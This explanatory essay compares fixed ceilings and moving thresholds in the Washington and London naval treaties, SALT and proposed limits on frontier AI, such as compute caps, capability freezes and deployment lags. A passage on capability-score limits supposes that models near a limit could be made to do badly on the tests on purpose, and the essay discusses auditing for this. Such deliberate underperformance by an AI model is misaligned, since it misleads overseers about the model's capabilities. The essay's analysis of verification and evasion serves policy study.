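# Fixed capability ceilings and moving thresholds in arms control and AI

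## What is the difference between a fixed ceiling and a moving threshold?

A fixed ceiling limits a technology by a reference that does not change once the parties have agreed to it, such as a number, a named system or the state of the art on a given date. A moving threshold is a limit that changes on a schedule, after a review, or because its drafters defined it relative to something that itself changes. Governments have used both on weapons for decades. In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty at Washington that capped the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers, and the caps stayed the same for the life of the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union set similar limits on missile launchers in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements of 1972 and 1979. The Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, uses a moving threshold.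 Its forty-odd member states coordinate their export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, and they revise their common list of controlled goods every year.

AI has revived the question. After a weekend in Berkeley with AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders, Newton (2026) described an "emerging push" to consider limits on how smart a language model can be, in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* Some current proposals would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, while others would let the limit rise, some months behind the newest model. These proposals can be compared with each other, or with a naval treaty, by what the limit measures, what reference the drafters tie it to, what happens above it, and who may change it.

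### Capability or a proxy

The naval powers limited tonnage and gun calibre because fighting power has no unit in which a treaty could set a limit. Tonnage and calibre were proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the thing that matters.

Even as a proxy, tonnage is a complicated measurement (Naval Gazing, 2018), so the powers needed a common standard. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), the official British print, defines it for a ship ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. A navy could therefore load more fuel without increasing a ship's treaty tonnage.

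For AI, the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's internal numbers, or parameters, until its output improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this total as a key determinant of what a model can do. Training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. People write the very large training totals as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

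Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous, so the stop has to come before training. A limit on operations can apply at that point because a developer can estimate a run's compute in advance, whereas testing has to wait until the model exists.

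Compute has a version of the fuel problem. A company could train a huge model, use its output to teach a small one (distillation), and declare only the small one's operations. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) closes that gap by adding the larger model's training to the total. Scher and colleagues address another way to evade the limit, using less precise and less demanding arithmetic, by counting it in whichever of two ways gives the higher figure.

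Someone who distrusts proxies such as compute can try to limit capability directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, suggests using a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A company near the limit would then have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably catch this. The group also grants that the pace of AI progress is only an "imperfect proxy" for its real concern, risk. A capability limit therefore tracks risk more closely than a compute limit does, but still imperfectly.

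### Why a fixed proxy does not fix capability

The Washington powers agreed that no warship other than a battleship or aircraft carrier would exceed 10,000 tons or, if laid down after the treaty, carry guns above 8 inches. A 10,000-ton cruiser of the mid-1930s was as legal as one from just after the signing, but it could be a better ship, because engineers had learned to get the same speed and strength out of less weight and could use the weight saved for armour.

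The same holds for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods and data, lowers the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it can continue while the treaty's limit stays fixed. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their limit when the agreement takes effect will be more capable, "potentially much more", than models trained with the same compute at the time of writing. They would therefore restrict AI research as well, whereas the naval powers did not restrict research on boilers or steel. A moving threshold can also move down, and the parties would have to keep lowering it if they wanted to hold capability constant through compute alone.

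Upgrades to existing ships and AI models need a separate rule. With a few exceptions, the naval powers let each other rebuild old battleships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, adding no more than 3,000 tons to each ship. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI, under which developers could use at most 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that predates the agreement, a tenth of the limit for a new model.

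### How many, and how powerful

The Washington treaty limits tonnage in two ways. The total of 525,000 tons of battleships for the United States is a quantitative limit, which restricts how much a party may hold. The maximum of 35,000 tons for any one battleship is a qualitative limit, which restricts how powerful each item may be. Dividing the total by the maximum per ship gives fifteen ships, the number that the treaty's replacement tables eventually reach for the United States and Britain. Japan, with 315,000 tons, gets nine. For cruisers, the powers agreed only on a qualitative limit, so each could build as many as it could pay for.

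A cap on the compute of each training run is qualitative too. It would not by itself stop a company from running a million copies of a permitted model. The nearest quantitative counterpart is a limit on the share of a company's computing power that may go into making AI more capable. elifland and romeo (2026) call this an "AI R&D compute cap" in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. It is easy to confuse with a cap on training compute, but a company could comply with either one while breaking the other.

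### A number, a dated system or a moving comparator

The simplest way to define a fixed ceiling is with a number, but it can also be defined by naming specific systems, as the Washington treaty did when it listed the individual battleships each power could keep. The equivalent in AI is a capability freeze, which sets a fixed ceiling on how capable a model can be if it is to be built, or if it is to be used for AI research. elifland and romeo discuss the research version, in which nobody may use a model above the ceiling for AI R&D. If the ceiling is set at the level of the best model on 1 January 2027, it is still at that level in 2030.

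A threshold moves when it is defined relative to the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the frontier models of March 2025. A rule about "frontier models" now refers to different models, while a rule that names o3 still refers to o3.

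A deployment lag, or waiting period, sets a threshold that rises without a vote. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A model finished in January becomes usable in October, and a better one finished in March becomes usable in December. elifland and romeo allow a second reading, in which a company may use a brand-new model if it is no more capable than what the company had trained by the start of the lag. A developer could then switch immediately to a new model that is cheaper but no more capable.

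People are the loosest comparator so far. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the phrase "evolving limits" and takes it as a fancy way of saying that there are none. This is too hasty as a judgment of moving limits in general, since a nine-month lag puts the newest models off limits for research at any given moment. But a limit that keeps rising doesn't permanently rule out any level of capability, so it offers only delay to someone who fears a particular level.

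### Cap or trigger

A cap forbids anything above a set level, while a trigger only imposes duties above it, such as reporting or testing. People can easily miss this difference when they compare thresholds only by their numbers.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the class "with systemic risk", which carries extra duties. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, the developer would not have had to report the run, because the reporting duty began at 10^26. (*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists both figures alongside treaty proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25.) Under Aguirre's plan, the developer would have to register the run but could go ahead, since the ban starts at 10^27. Scher and colleagues would forbid the run because it is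 thirty times their cap.

Rules that require permission blur the distinction. In the same draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring. A government can refuse an export licence. OpenAI's other principle, in Downes's summary, is that progress past each successive capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. These rules are triggers because there is a lawful way to proceed, but a trigger becomes a cap if the regulator never grants permission.

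A misplaced trigger mostly causes paperwork or a missed report, while a misplaced cap either gives up the benefits of the models it forbids or fails to provide the safety its drafters wanted.

### Who may change the line

A fixed ceiling can be changed, but it stays the same unless the parties agree to change it. The Washington powers could amend their treaty by mutual agreement, and the United States had to arrange a conference of all five after eight years "in view of possible technical and scientific developments". If the five failed to agree on something new, the old numbers stood for as long as the treaty did. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same default. The United States and China would sit on an executive council, and a change on which they could not agree would fail.

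With a deployment lag, by contrast, the threshold rises by default if nobody acts. A regulator can still adjust the length of the wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, includes speed limits among his five principles for legislation. In the passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the wait is perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially.

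The Wassenaar Arrangement falls between a fixed ceiling and a moving threshold. Its members hold regular reviews, but each change needs consensus. Bommasani and colleagues, who regard thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary", want lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating its value. Being able to replace the metric matters most when it is a proxy, because updating a FLOP threshold will not help if compute stops tracking capability.

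| Limit | What it measures | Reference | Above the line | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval tonnage limits, 1922 | Tons, a proxy for fighting power | Fixed numbers | Cap | The five powers, by mutual agreement |
| SALT, 1972 and 1979 | Mainly missile launchers, a proxy for striking power | Fixed numbers | Cap | The two governments, by agreement |
| Wassenaar lists | Technical specifications, a proxy for military use | Numbers under yearly review | Trigger (export licence) | Member states, by consensus |
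| AI compute cap, as in Scher and colleagues | Training compute, a proxy for capability | Fixed number | Cap, with a trigger at a lower level | US-China council, by consensus |
| Capability freeze | Capability, through tests | Chosen level or dated model | Cap on building or on use in AI research | Whoever set the level |
| Deployment lag | Usually a model's age, a proxy for capability | The frontier of some months ago | Cap on use in AI research | Rises by itself; a regulator may alter the wait |

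### Checkability, erosion and the incentive to evade

These choices describe a limit, but whether it will work depends on whether the parties can check on each other, how quickly technical progress weakens the limit, and who would gain by evading it.

How easily a limit can be checked depends heavily on what it measures. A battleship takes years to build in plain view in a shipyard, while a training run happens inside a data centre. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the way to get around almost any restriction on the inputs to AI research is to do the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors effectively. This applies to a waiting period as much as to a compute cap, even though the rule for a waiting period need not mention compute.

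Fixed and moving limits erode differently. A fixed proxy erodes when each permitted ship or model can do more from one year to the next. A capability freeze does not erode in that way, as long as its tests stay good. A moving threshold is supposed to rise, but its distance from the frontier can shrink or grow, because nine months of progress may be a small step in one period and a very large one in another.

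A party's incentive to evade the rules depends on the gap between what they allow and what it could build if it ignored them. This gap matters both for secret cheating and for breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks the agreement and rapidly passes the limit. Under a ceiling that actually holds capability still, the gap tends to widen as knowledge accumulates, so the reward for breakout grows as the agreement ages. Under a deployment lag, a cheater gains a head start roughly as long as the lag. Whether a head start of a few months is worth the risk depends on how much AI can speed up AI research in that time.

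## What did the naval treaties cap, and how did navies respond?

The five naval powers were subject to fixed ceilings from the signing of the Washington treaty in February 1922 until the end of 1936. Before the Washington conference, they were close to a race to build warships. The United States was building a navy meant to be as strong as any other, and Japan planned an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain had stopped building, partly hoping the others would stop too. John Maurer finds in his essay for Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) that by the winter of 1920-21 the British government had reluctantly concluded that it would have to compete.

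Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference by proposing that everyone stop work on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many old ones and start no more for ten years. He got most of what he wanted. According to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the United States agreed to forgo 771,000 tons of these ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

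### The limits

The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), divides capital-ship tonnage between the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy. Japan's navy had calculated that it needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, but Japan accepted 60 percent. According to the U.S. Army, American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegates' instructions and knew the lowest ratio they could accept. In return, Japan got a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of the western Pacific, which made it much harder for an American fleet to fight there.

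The building holiday ran until November 1931, except that Britain could build two new battleships to match the latest American and Japanese ones, and the United States could finish two that were nearly complete. Two later treaties, both signed in London, changed the limits. The first was the 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), which the treaty of March 1936 replaced.

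| | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each capital ship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Unchanged | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns; 16-inch from 1937; 45,000 tons from 1938 |
| All capital ships | US and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, France and Italy 175,000 each | Totals unchanged; nine ships retired early | No total |
| Each carrier | 27,000 tons (two may reach 33,000), 8-inch guns | Unchanged for large carriers | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
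| All carriers | US and Britain 135,000 tons each, Japan 81,000, France and Italy 60,000 each | Unchanged, but small carriers now count | No total |
| Each cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 10,000 tons, in two classes by gun calibre | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| All cruisers | No total | US 323,500 tons, Britain 339,000, Japan 208,850 | No total |
| Submarines | No specific limit | 2,000 tons each, with a few exceptions; 52,700 tons in all for the US, Britain and Japan | 2,000 tons each |

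All these figures are in standard displacement, the treaty measure that leaves out fuel and reserve boiler water. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) traces the omission to the American delegates, who objected to the obvious measure, a ship with an agreed fraction of its fuel and stores aboard. Their ships had to cross the Pacific, while an Italian ship only had to cross the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American cruiser would have to give up guns or armour for range. Leaving fuel out reduced this disadvantage but did not remove it, because large tanks need a larger hull even when empty.

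It also made the limit harder to check. No ship went to sea in the standard condition, so a foreign observer could not work out treaty tonnage from how deep a hull sat in the water unless he knew how much fuel was aboard. The Italian cruiser *Zara* was nominally a 10,000-ton ship, but ships of her class displaced up to 14,330 tons fully loaded, according to Comando Supremo's *Background on Zara Class Cruisers*. Roughly 3,000 tons of the difference was fuel and water, which the treaty allowed, and at least 1,300 tons was over the limit.

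### Better ships at the same weight

Designers working to a fixed weight limit looked for ways to save weight. In the two battleships Britain built under the treaty, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, they put all nine 16-inch guns ahead of the bridge so that the thickest armour had to cover a shorter stretch of hull. Others traded engine power for armour. Regia Marina's *Italian Cruisers* contrasts the *Trento* type, which had 150,000 horsepower and thin armour, with the *Zara* type, which had 95,000 horsepower and armour almost twice as thick, though the tonnage above shows that some of that armour was possible only because the ships exceeded the limit.

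*Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (Naval Gazing, 2019) recounts that by the mid-1930s the British did not believe a 35,000-ton battleship could combine 16-inch guns with enough armour and the speed it now needed. The Americans tried anyway with the *South Dakota* class, which Naval Gazing rates as the best of the treaty battleships.

Refits improved the old ships too. The deck armour that the treaty let navies add against air attack also helped against shells falling steeply from long range, which the delegates seem not to have realised. Better aiming equipment had made longer ranges useful, but guns had to tilt further up to reach them. The treaty forbade changes to the "general type of mounting" of the main guns. The United States at first took this to rule out higher elevation, but later adopted Britain's reading that it did not.

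### The limit as a target

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, figures taken from an existing British class, the *Hawkins*. It did not limit the number of cruisers because Britain, which wanted 70 to police its empire, had refused. The maximum soon became the standard size, and navies called the result a "treaty cruiser". *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) quotes Stephen Roskill, a historian of the interwar Royal Navy, who concluded that the conference had ensured that cruisers would become substantially bigger and more heavily armed.

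Even the British disliked the larger treaty cruisers. In March 1931 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the Royal Navy would build no more of them, and called them a "hybrid type born of political expediency", according to the press report *Royal Navy Cruisers*. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, Britain had tried to move all navies towards smaller cruisers of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. But it wanted at least twice the total tonnage that the Americans proposed, and the conference failed.

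How close a country built to its treaty limits depended on how much it wanted to spend. Jon T. Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy and defended the treaties in 1991, compares the carrier fleets of 1936. Japan had three carriers totalling 79,000 tons, almost its full allowance. The United States also had three, but was more than 50,000 tons below its limit. The two carrier fleets were therefore close to equal, although the treaties allowed a 5:3 ratio in the United States' favor.

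### Into other classes

The 1922 treaty set no limit on total tonnage for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and navies kept competing in those types. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States, and it had narrowed the American lead in destroyers and submarines. According to the historian Sadao Asada, the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for the battleships it could not build.

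The Oxford political scientist Hedley Bull made the best-known version of this argument in the 1970s. According to Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Bull thought limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on alternatives, particularly carriers and submarines, and he warned American and Soviet negotiators that a treaty covering only intercontinental nuclear weapons could have the same effect.

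The treaty also capped carriers, but far above anything in existence. When the United States accepted a limit of 135,000 tons, its only carrier was the 12,000-ton *Langley*. Japan was allowed 81,000 tons and had the 7,500-ton *Hosho*. Hoffman's evidence from budget requests suggests that the admirals would not have used this allowance by choice. In the 1920s the US Navy's general board put battleship modernisation first and carriers last, and once the end of the treaties was in sight it went back to requesting more battleships than carriers, seven to one in 1934. *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the first big American carriers, began as battlecruisers that would otherwise have been scrapped under the treaty. Bull was therefore right that the limits redirected effort, but in this case they pushed the navies towards the ships that mattered most in the next war.

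The treaties' definitions also left loopholes. The 1922 treaty counted a ship as a carrier only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so a navy could build smaller ones outside its total until the 1930 treaty closed the gap. The 1930 treaty divided cruisers into heavy and light by the calibre of their guns. Japan built the *Mogami* class as light cruisers, but their turret rings were the same size as those of its 8-inch mounts, as a commenter at Naval Gazing points out. This let Japan prepare lawfully for breakout, and it swapped the guns after the treaties lapsed. The 1930 treaty did define its exemptions for small warships more tightly. It exempted all surface warships of 600 tons or less, but exempted those between 600 and 2,000 tons only if they had no torpedoes, no more than four guns above 3 inches, no gun above 6.1 inches, and a designed speed of at most twenty knots, which left little in that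 range worth exploiting.

### Hidden tonnage

Some ships simply weighed more than their governments admitted.

| Ships | Declared or permitted | Actual standard displacement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* (US) | 33,000 tons | 36,000 tons | 9% |
| *Zara* class (Italy) | 10,000 tons | At least 11,300 tons | At least 13% |
| Worst Japanese cruisers | Up to 10,000 tons | Up to 3,000 tons above the declared figure | About 30% |
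| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 tons | About 42,600 tons | 22% |

The American navy relied more on its reading of the rules than on concealment. It could not turn the two hulls into effective carriers within 33,000 tons, so it claimed the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships and officially listed the carriers at 33,000 tons. The Japanese figure comes from Hoffman, and Naval Gazing describes the *Mogami* class as probably the worst violation. Germany had not signed the Washington treaty, but in 1935 it agreed with Britain to keep to the same limits in return for a fleet of up to 35 percent of British strength. The figure for *Bismarck*'s excess comes from a design history at NavWeaps.

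Hoffman is right to take the Japanese battleship *Yamato* off such lists. Japan began designing her in 1934 but did not lay her keel until 1937, after its naval treaty obligations had ended. People often include her because at 72,000 tons she was twice the old limit.

Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could falsify its reports and hide perhaps 30 percent extra weight before the cheating became obvious. If so, the ceiling still constrained navies that broke it. A rival might face a "10,000-ton" cruiser that actually weighed 12,000 tons, which was better than facing an openly declared 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns. Hoffman finds no sign that the extra tonnage decided any battle. He attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to tactics, training and weapons.

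### Checking without inspectors

None of the three treaties gave anyone the right to inspect a foreign ship, and the parties relied on reports from one another. In 1922 they agreed to report when they authorised, laid down and completed each replacement capital ship or carrier, with its tonnage, length, beam and draught. The 1936 treaty required the reports in advance. Each party sent the others its building programme early each year, followed by particulars such as guns, horsepower and designed speed, and could not lay a keel until the others had held those particulars for four months.

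Governments checked these reports against published budgets and what their naval attachés observed, and relied partly on luck. This was enough to count ships, because a party had to strip condemned ships within months and then sink them, break them up or turn them into targets, and nobody could build an extra battleship unnoticed.

In August 1936 an explosion of aviation fuel damaged the bow of the *Gorizia*, a sister ship of *Zara*, and she put into Gibraltar for repairs. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, British dockyard workers could easily tell that she was well over her declared weight. They reported it, but Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, never raised it with Rome. The case of *Bismarck* is similar but less well documented. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, some officers in British naval intelligence thought by early 1937 that the Germans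 were probably lying about her size, but the British government was trying to appease Hitler and did not want to hear it.

The democracies had good intelligence on Japanese battleships but could not prove that it was accurate. In December 1936 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Grew (1936), reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that the naval attachés there thought Japan might build battleships as large as 50,000 tons. His British colleague had told him in confidence that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns, and *Yamato* later carried guns of about that size. But accusing another government of breaking or evading a treaty had consequences well beyond naval policy. The website Navy General Board explains that such an accusation needed solid evidence, which the democracies did not have. They therefore wanted a rule that would let them respond without such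 evidence.

### How the parties tried to move the line

The London treaty of 1930 extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and filled the largest gap in the Washington treaty by setting total tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The heavy-cruiser limit also included a schedule. The United States could have eighteen ships, but agreed to start the last three one at a time from 1933, and the final two would not be complete until after the treaty expired. When the first fifteen were ready, Japan would have about 72 percent of the American tonnage.

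France and Italy refused to join in the new totals, so the other three were bound by a ceiling that outsiders could ignore. They responded by adding the first escalator clause. If a party judged that building by a power outside the agreement had materially affected its security, it could raise its tonnage by an amount it named, without anyone's consent, and the others could raise theirs in proportion. Britain made modest use of the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers that it would otherwise have had to dispose of, according to the Auckland Star's *Over Age Warships* (1936).

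In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. At the next London conference it proposed abolishing battleships and carriers and setting parity in everything else. When the British and Americans refused to change the ratio, its delegation left. Britain, the United States and France signed the 1936 treaty without Japan. It dropped the limits on totals and kept only qualitative limits and the exchange of information.

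Several of these limits could change. The 14-inch limit on battleship guns would revert to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused at the end of March, as the press report *Naval Armament Programmes* records, and the limit rose without a new negotiation. Article 25 turned fixed ceilings, including those on displacement, into moving thresholds that depended on what powers outside the treaty built. If such a power authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, any party could give notice that it meant to exceed them too, stating how far and why. The parties would then consult to keep the departures as small as possible, and after three months each was free to go ahead unless they had agreed otherwise.

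The three signatories soon used the clause. Early in 1938 they heard that Japan was building battleships of 46,000 tons, as Time reported, and asked Tokyo whether it was true. Japan declined to say. According to the contemporary press report *Naval Building*, it offered talks on total tonnage and called the question unfair because it implied that Japan was violating treaties it had not signed.

The three governments now had to decide whether Japan's refusal to give information was enough to justify departing from the treaty limits. According to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, France said it had not been able to establish that Japan was building above 35,000 tons, and asked the others to consider how a first departure would affect the navies still keeping to the treaty. The United States wanted to go ahead. In his answer of 8 March, *The Secretary of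 State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), Cordell Hull admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, the condition Article 25 required. He relied instead on Japan's refusal to give information. He also wanted no new upper limit.

Britain did want a limit. On 30 June 1938, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised it to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached" (Hansard, 1938). Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed a parallel protocol the same day, so suspicion about Japan had also raised the limit for a rival in Europe.

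The suspicion was correct. Japan had started building *Yamato* the year before, and the ship was far larger than even the rumours suggested. The escalator clause raised the limit, which was the right direction, but the evidence would not have met the clause's own condition. Because the parties did not know how big *Yamato* was, they could not base the new limit on its size, and the figure came out of bargaining between Washington and London.

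### The argument over the result

During the holiday, from 1922 to 1936, only Britain both started and completed a battleship, and the monster ships of 1921 never put to sea. Whether the treaties caused this is disputed. Bruce Berkowitz, whose book Maurer discusses, thought the Washington treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics had already ruled out heavy spending. Costlow, a critic of the treaties and a former Pentagon official, broadly agrees. Parliament and Congress were cutting naval budgets, and Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister who had designed the eight-eight fleet, said there had been no chance of building it and he wanted an opportunity to scrap it.

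Maurer replies that the wish to stop was not enough. Lloyd George, the British prime minister, sought a naval agreement with the United States at the Paris peace conference in 1919 and again through a special ambassador later that year, and failed both times. All three governments could want to save money and still keep building for fear of what the others would do. This seems the stronger argument for the ships of 1921, since unfinished hulls were in the yards and Britain was preparing to respond to them.

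The case for the treaties is weaker for the years that followed. Critics have long blamed them for leaving the United States and Britain unprepared in 1941. Hoffman answers that the two navies would have been no larger without the treaties: from 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised fewer ships than the treaties allowed, and President Hoover asked for no new ones. Krepon notes that Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in 1930, also blamed Congress and the president, whom the public supported. But if the Western powers were never going to build up to the limits, the limits saved them little money after the first large scrapping of ships. The treaties mainly held back Japan, which did want to build. It completed no new battleships during the building holiday, and after the 1930 treaty its other naval construction fell to a postwar low.

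Costlow makes a subtler version of the charge, which Hoffman's figures do not refute. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships partly because it expected the next conference to limit or scrap them, and the Admiralty thought it inadvisable to ask for more carriers while ministers hoped for further cuts. If so, the prospect of a lower ceiling caused some of the restraint that Hoffman attributes to thrift. The long pause in battleship building also badly damaged Britain's private battleship builders. Admiral Beatty, one of the British delegates, had argued at Washington for slowing construction rather than stopping it.

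Japan left the treaties even though their terms favored it. They gave it 60 percent of America's tonnage when its economy was 18 percent the size of America's. Katō Tomosaburō had told his colleagues that Japan benefited from keeping the Americans tied to the ratio. But many of his officers saw the ratio only as a permanent second rank, a grievance that a ceiling on AI could also create. And since the United States was not building up to its own limit, a Japanese admiral in the 1930s could easily conclude that Japan would lose little by leaving.

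When the limits ended, Japan was ahead of the United States in cruisers and level in carriers. The Americans had begun to rearm in earnest only in 1934, but by 1939 they had more ships under construction than Japan did. In a September 1941 paper, which Costlow quotes, the Japanese government warned that the American navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, and gave this as a reason to attack soon.

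## How did SALT and later nuclear treaties deal with weapons that kept improving?

In the SALT negotiations, which began in November 1969, the Americans and the Soviets needed something they could count without visiting each other's bases. They settled on launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that fire nuclear missiles. The agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972 froze launchers at roughly their existing numbers. Eighteen years later the number of launchers had hardly changed, but the average launcher could hit four or five targets instead of one.

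### The freeze of 1972

Under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement*, neither side could start building additional fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. The text gives no number for these launchers, so the ceiling was whatever each side already had or was building. That was 1,054 for the United States and, by American estimate, 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the US government narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). A protocol set numbers for submarine missiles. The United States could go from 656 tubes to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by retiring an older launcher for each new one.

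Many Americans disliked the unequal numbers. The administration replied in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers anyway, while the Soviet Union was still building them. This argument had some merit. In late 1966 the Pentagon had expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 ICBM launchers by mid-1968. By mid-1972 it had nearly three times as many finished or under construction, and the freeze stopped that growth.

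Launchers suited the negotiators because a silo takes a long time to dig, stays in place and shows up in satellite photographs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that verification relied on satellites rather than on-site inspectors. The agreement calls such methods "national technical means", which include satellites, radars and anything else a country can operate without entering the other's territory. Unlike the naval treaties, the agreement committed each side not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them.

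Satellites could detect new excavations but could not always show what they were for. In the 1970s, American analysts found that the Soviet Union was digging extra silos of an unusual design. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists these silos first among alleged Soviet breaches. The Soviet Union said they were underground control posts, and the United States accepted this after monitoring them for several years.

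The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads a missile could carry, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It also allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles, and set no limit on accuracy. Accuracy matters more than explosive power against a buried concrete silo. Analysts commonly rate a warhead's effect on such a target as proportional to Y^(2/3)/C², where Y is the explosive yield and C is the radius within which half of the warheads fall. Halving C makes a warhead four times as effective, while the same gain from yield alone would require eight times the yield.

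### Several warheads on one missile

The largest change came from the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and releases them one at a time on different paths, so each can hit a separate target. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. The Soviet Union followed in 1974.

The 1990 figures in this table come from data the two governments exchanged for their next major treaty. Before MIRVs, each launcher could hit one target, so the 1972 column is also a rough count of targets.

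| | Launchers, 1972 | Launchers, 1990 | Warheads on them, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, land-based | 1,054 | 1,000 | 2,450 |
| US, submarines | 656 | 672 | 5,760 |
| **US total** | **1,710** | **1,672** | **8,210** |
| Soviet, land-based | 1,618 | 1,398 | 6,612 |
| Soviet, submarines | 740 | 940 | 2,804 |
| **Soviet total** | **2,358** | **2,338** | **9,416** |

The launcher ceiling held for almost two decades, long after the Interim Agreement's five-year term, but it did very little to limit the number of warheads. It had begun to lose its effect before anyone signed the agreement. In June 1972 Nixon's aide Alexander Haig wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to defend the unequal launcher numbers. Haig argued that American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 on Soviet ones. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) includes the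 letter in its history of the episode and takes its title from a warning by Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator. Smith told Nixon in 1969 that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, it uses two missiles to destroy one. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy five silos with one missile. If those silos also hold ten-warhead missiles, the defender loses fifty warheads to the attacker's ten. In a crisis, both sides then have a reason to fire early.

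### Why nobody banned them in time

A ban on MIRVs would have been easiest to check before either side had finished testing them. American intelligence could detect flight tests from a distance, but once a design worked, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo had one warhead or several. Smith proposed stopping both sides where they were by banning MIRVs and missile defences. Kieninger shows that Nixon would not let him propose this to the Soviet delegation.

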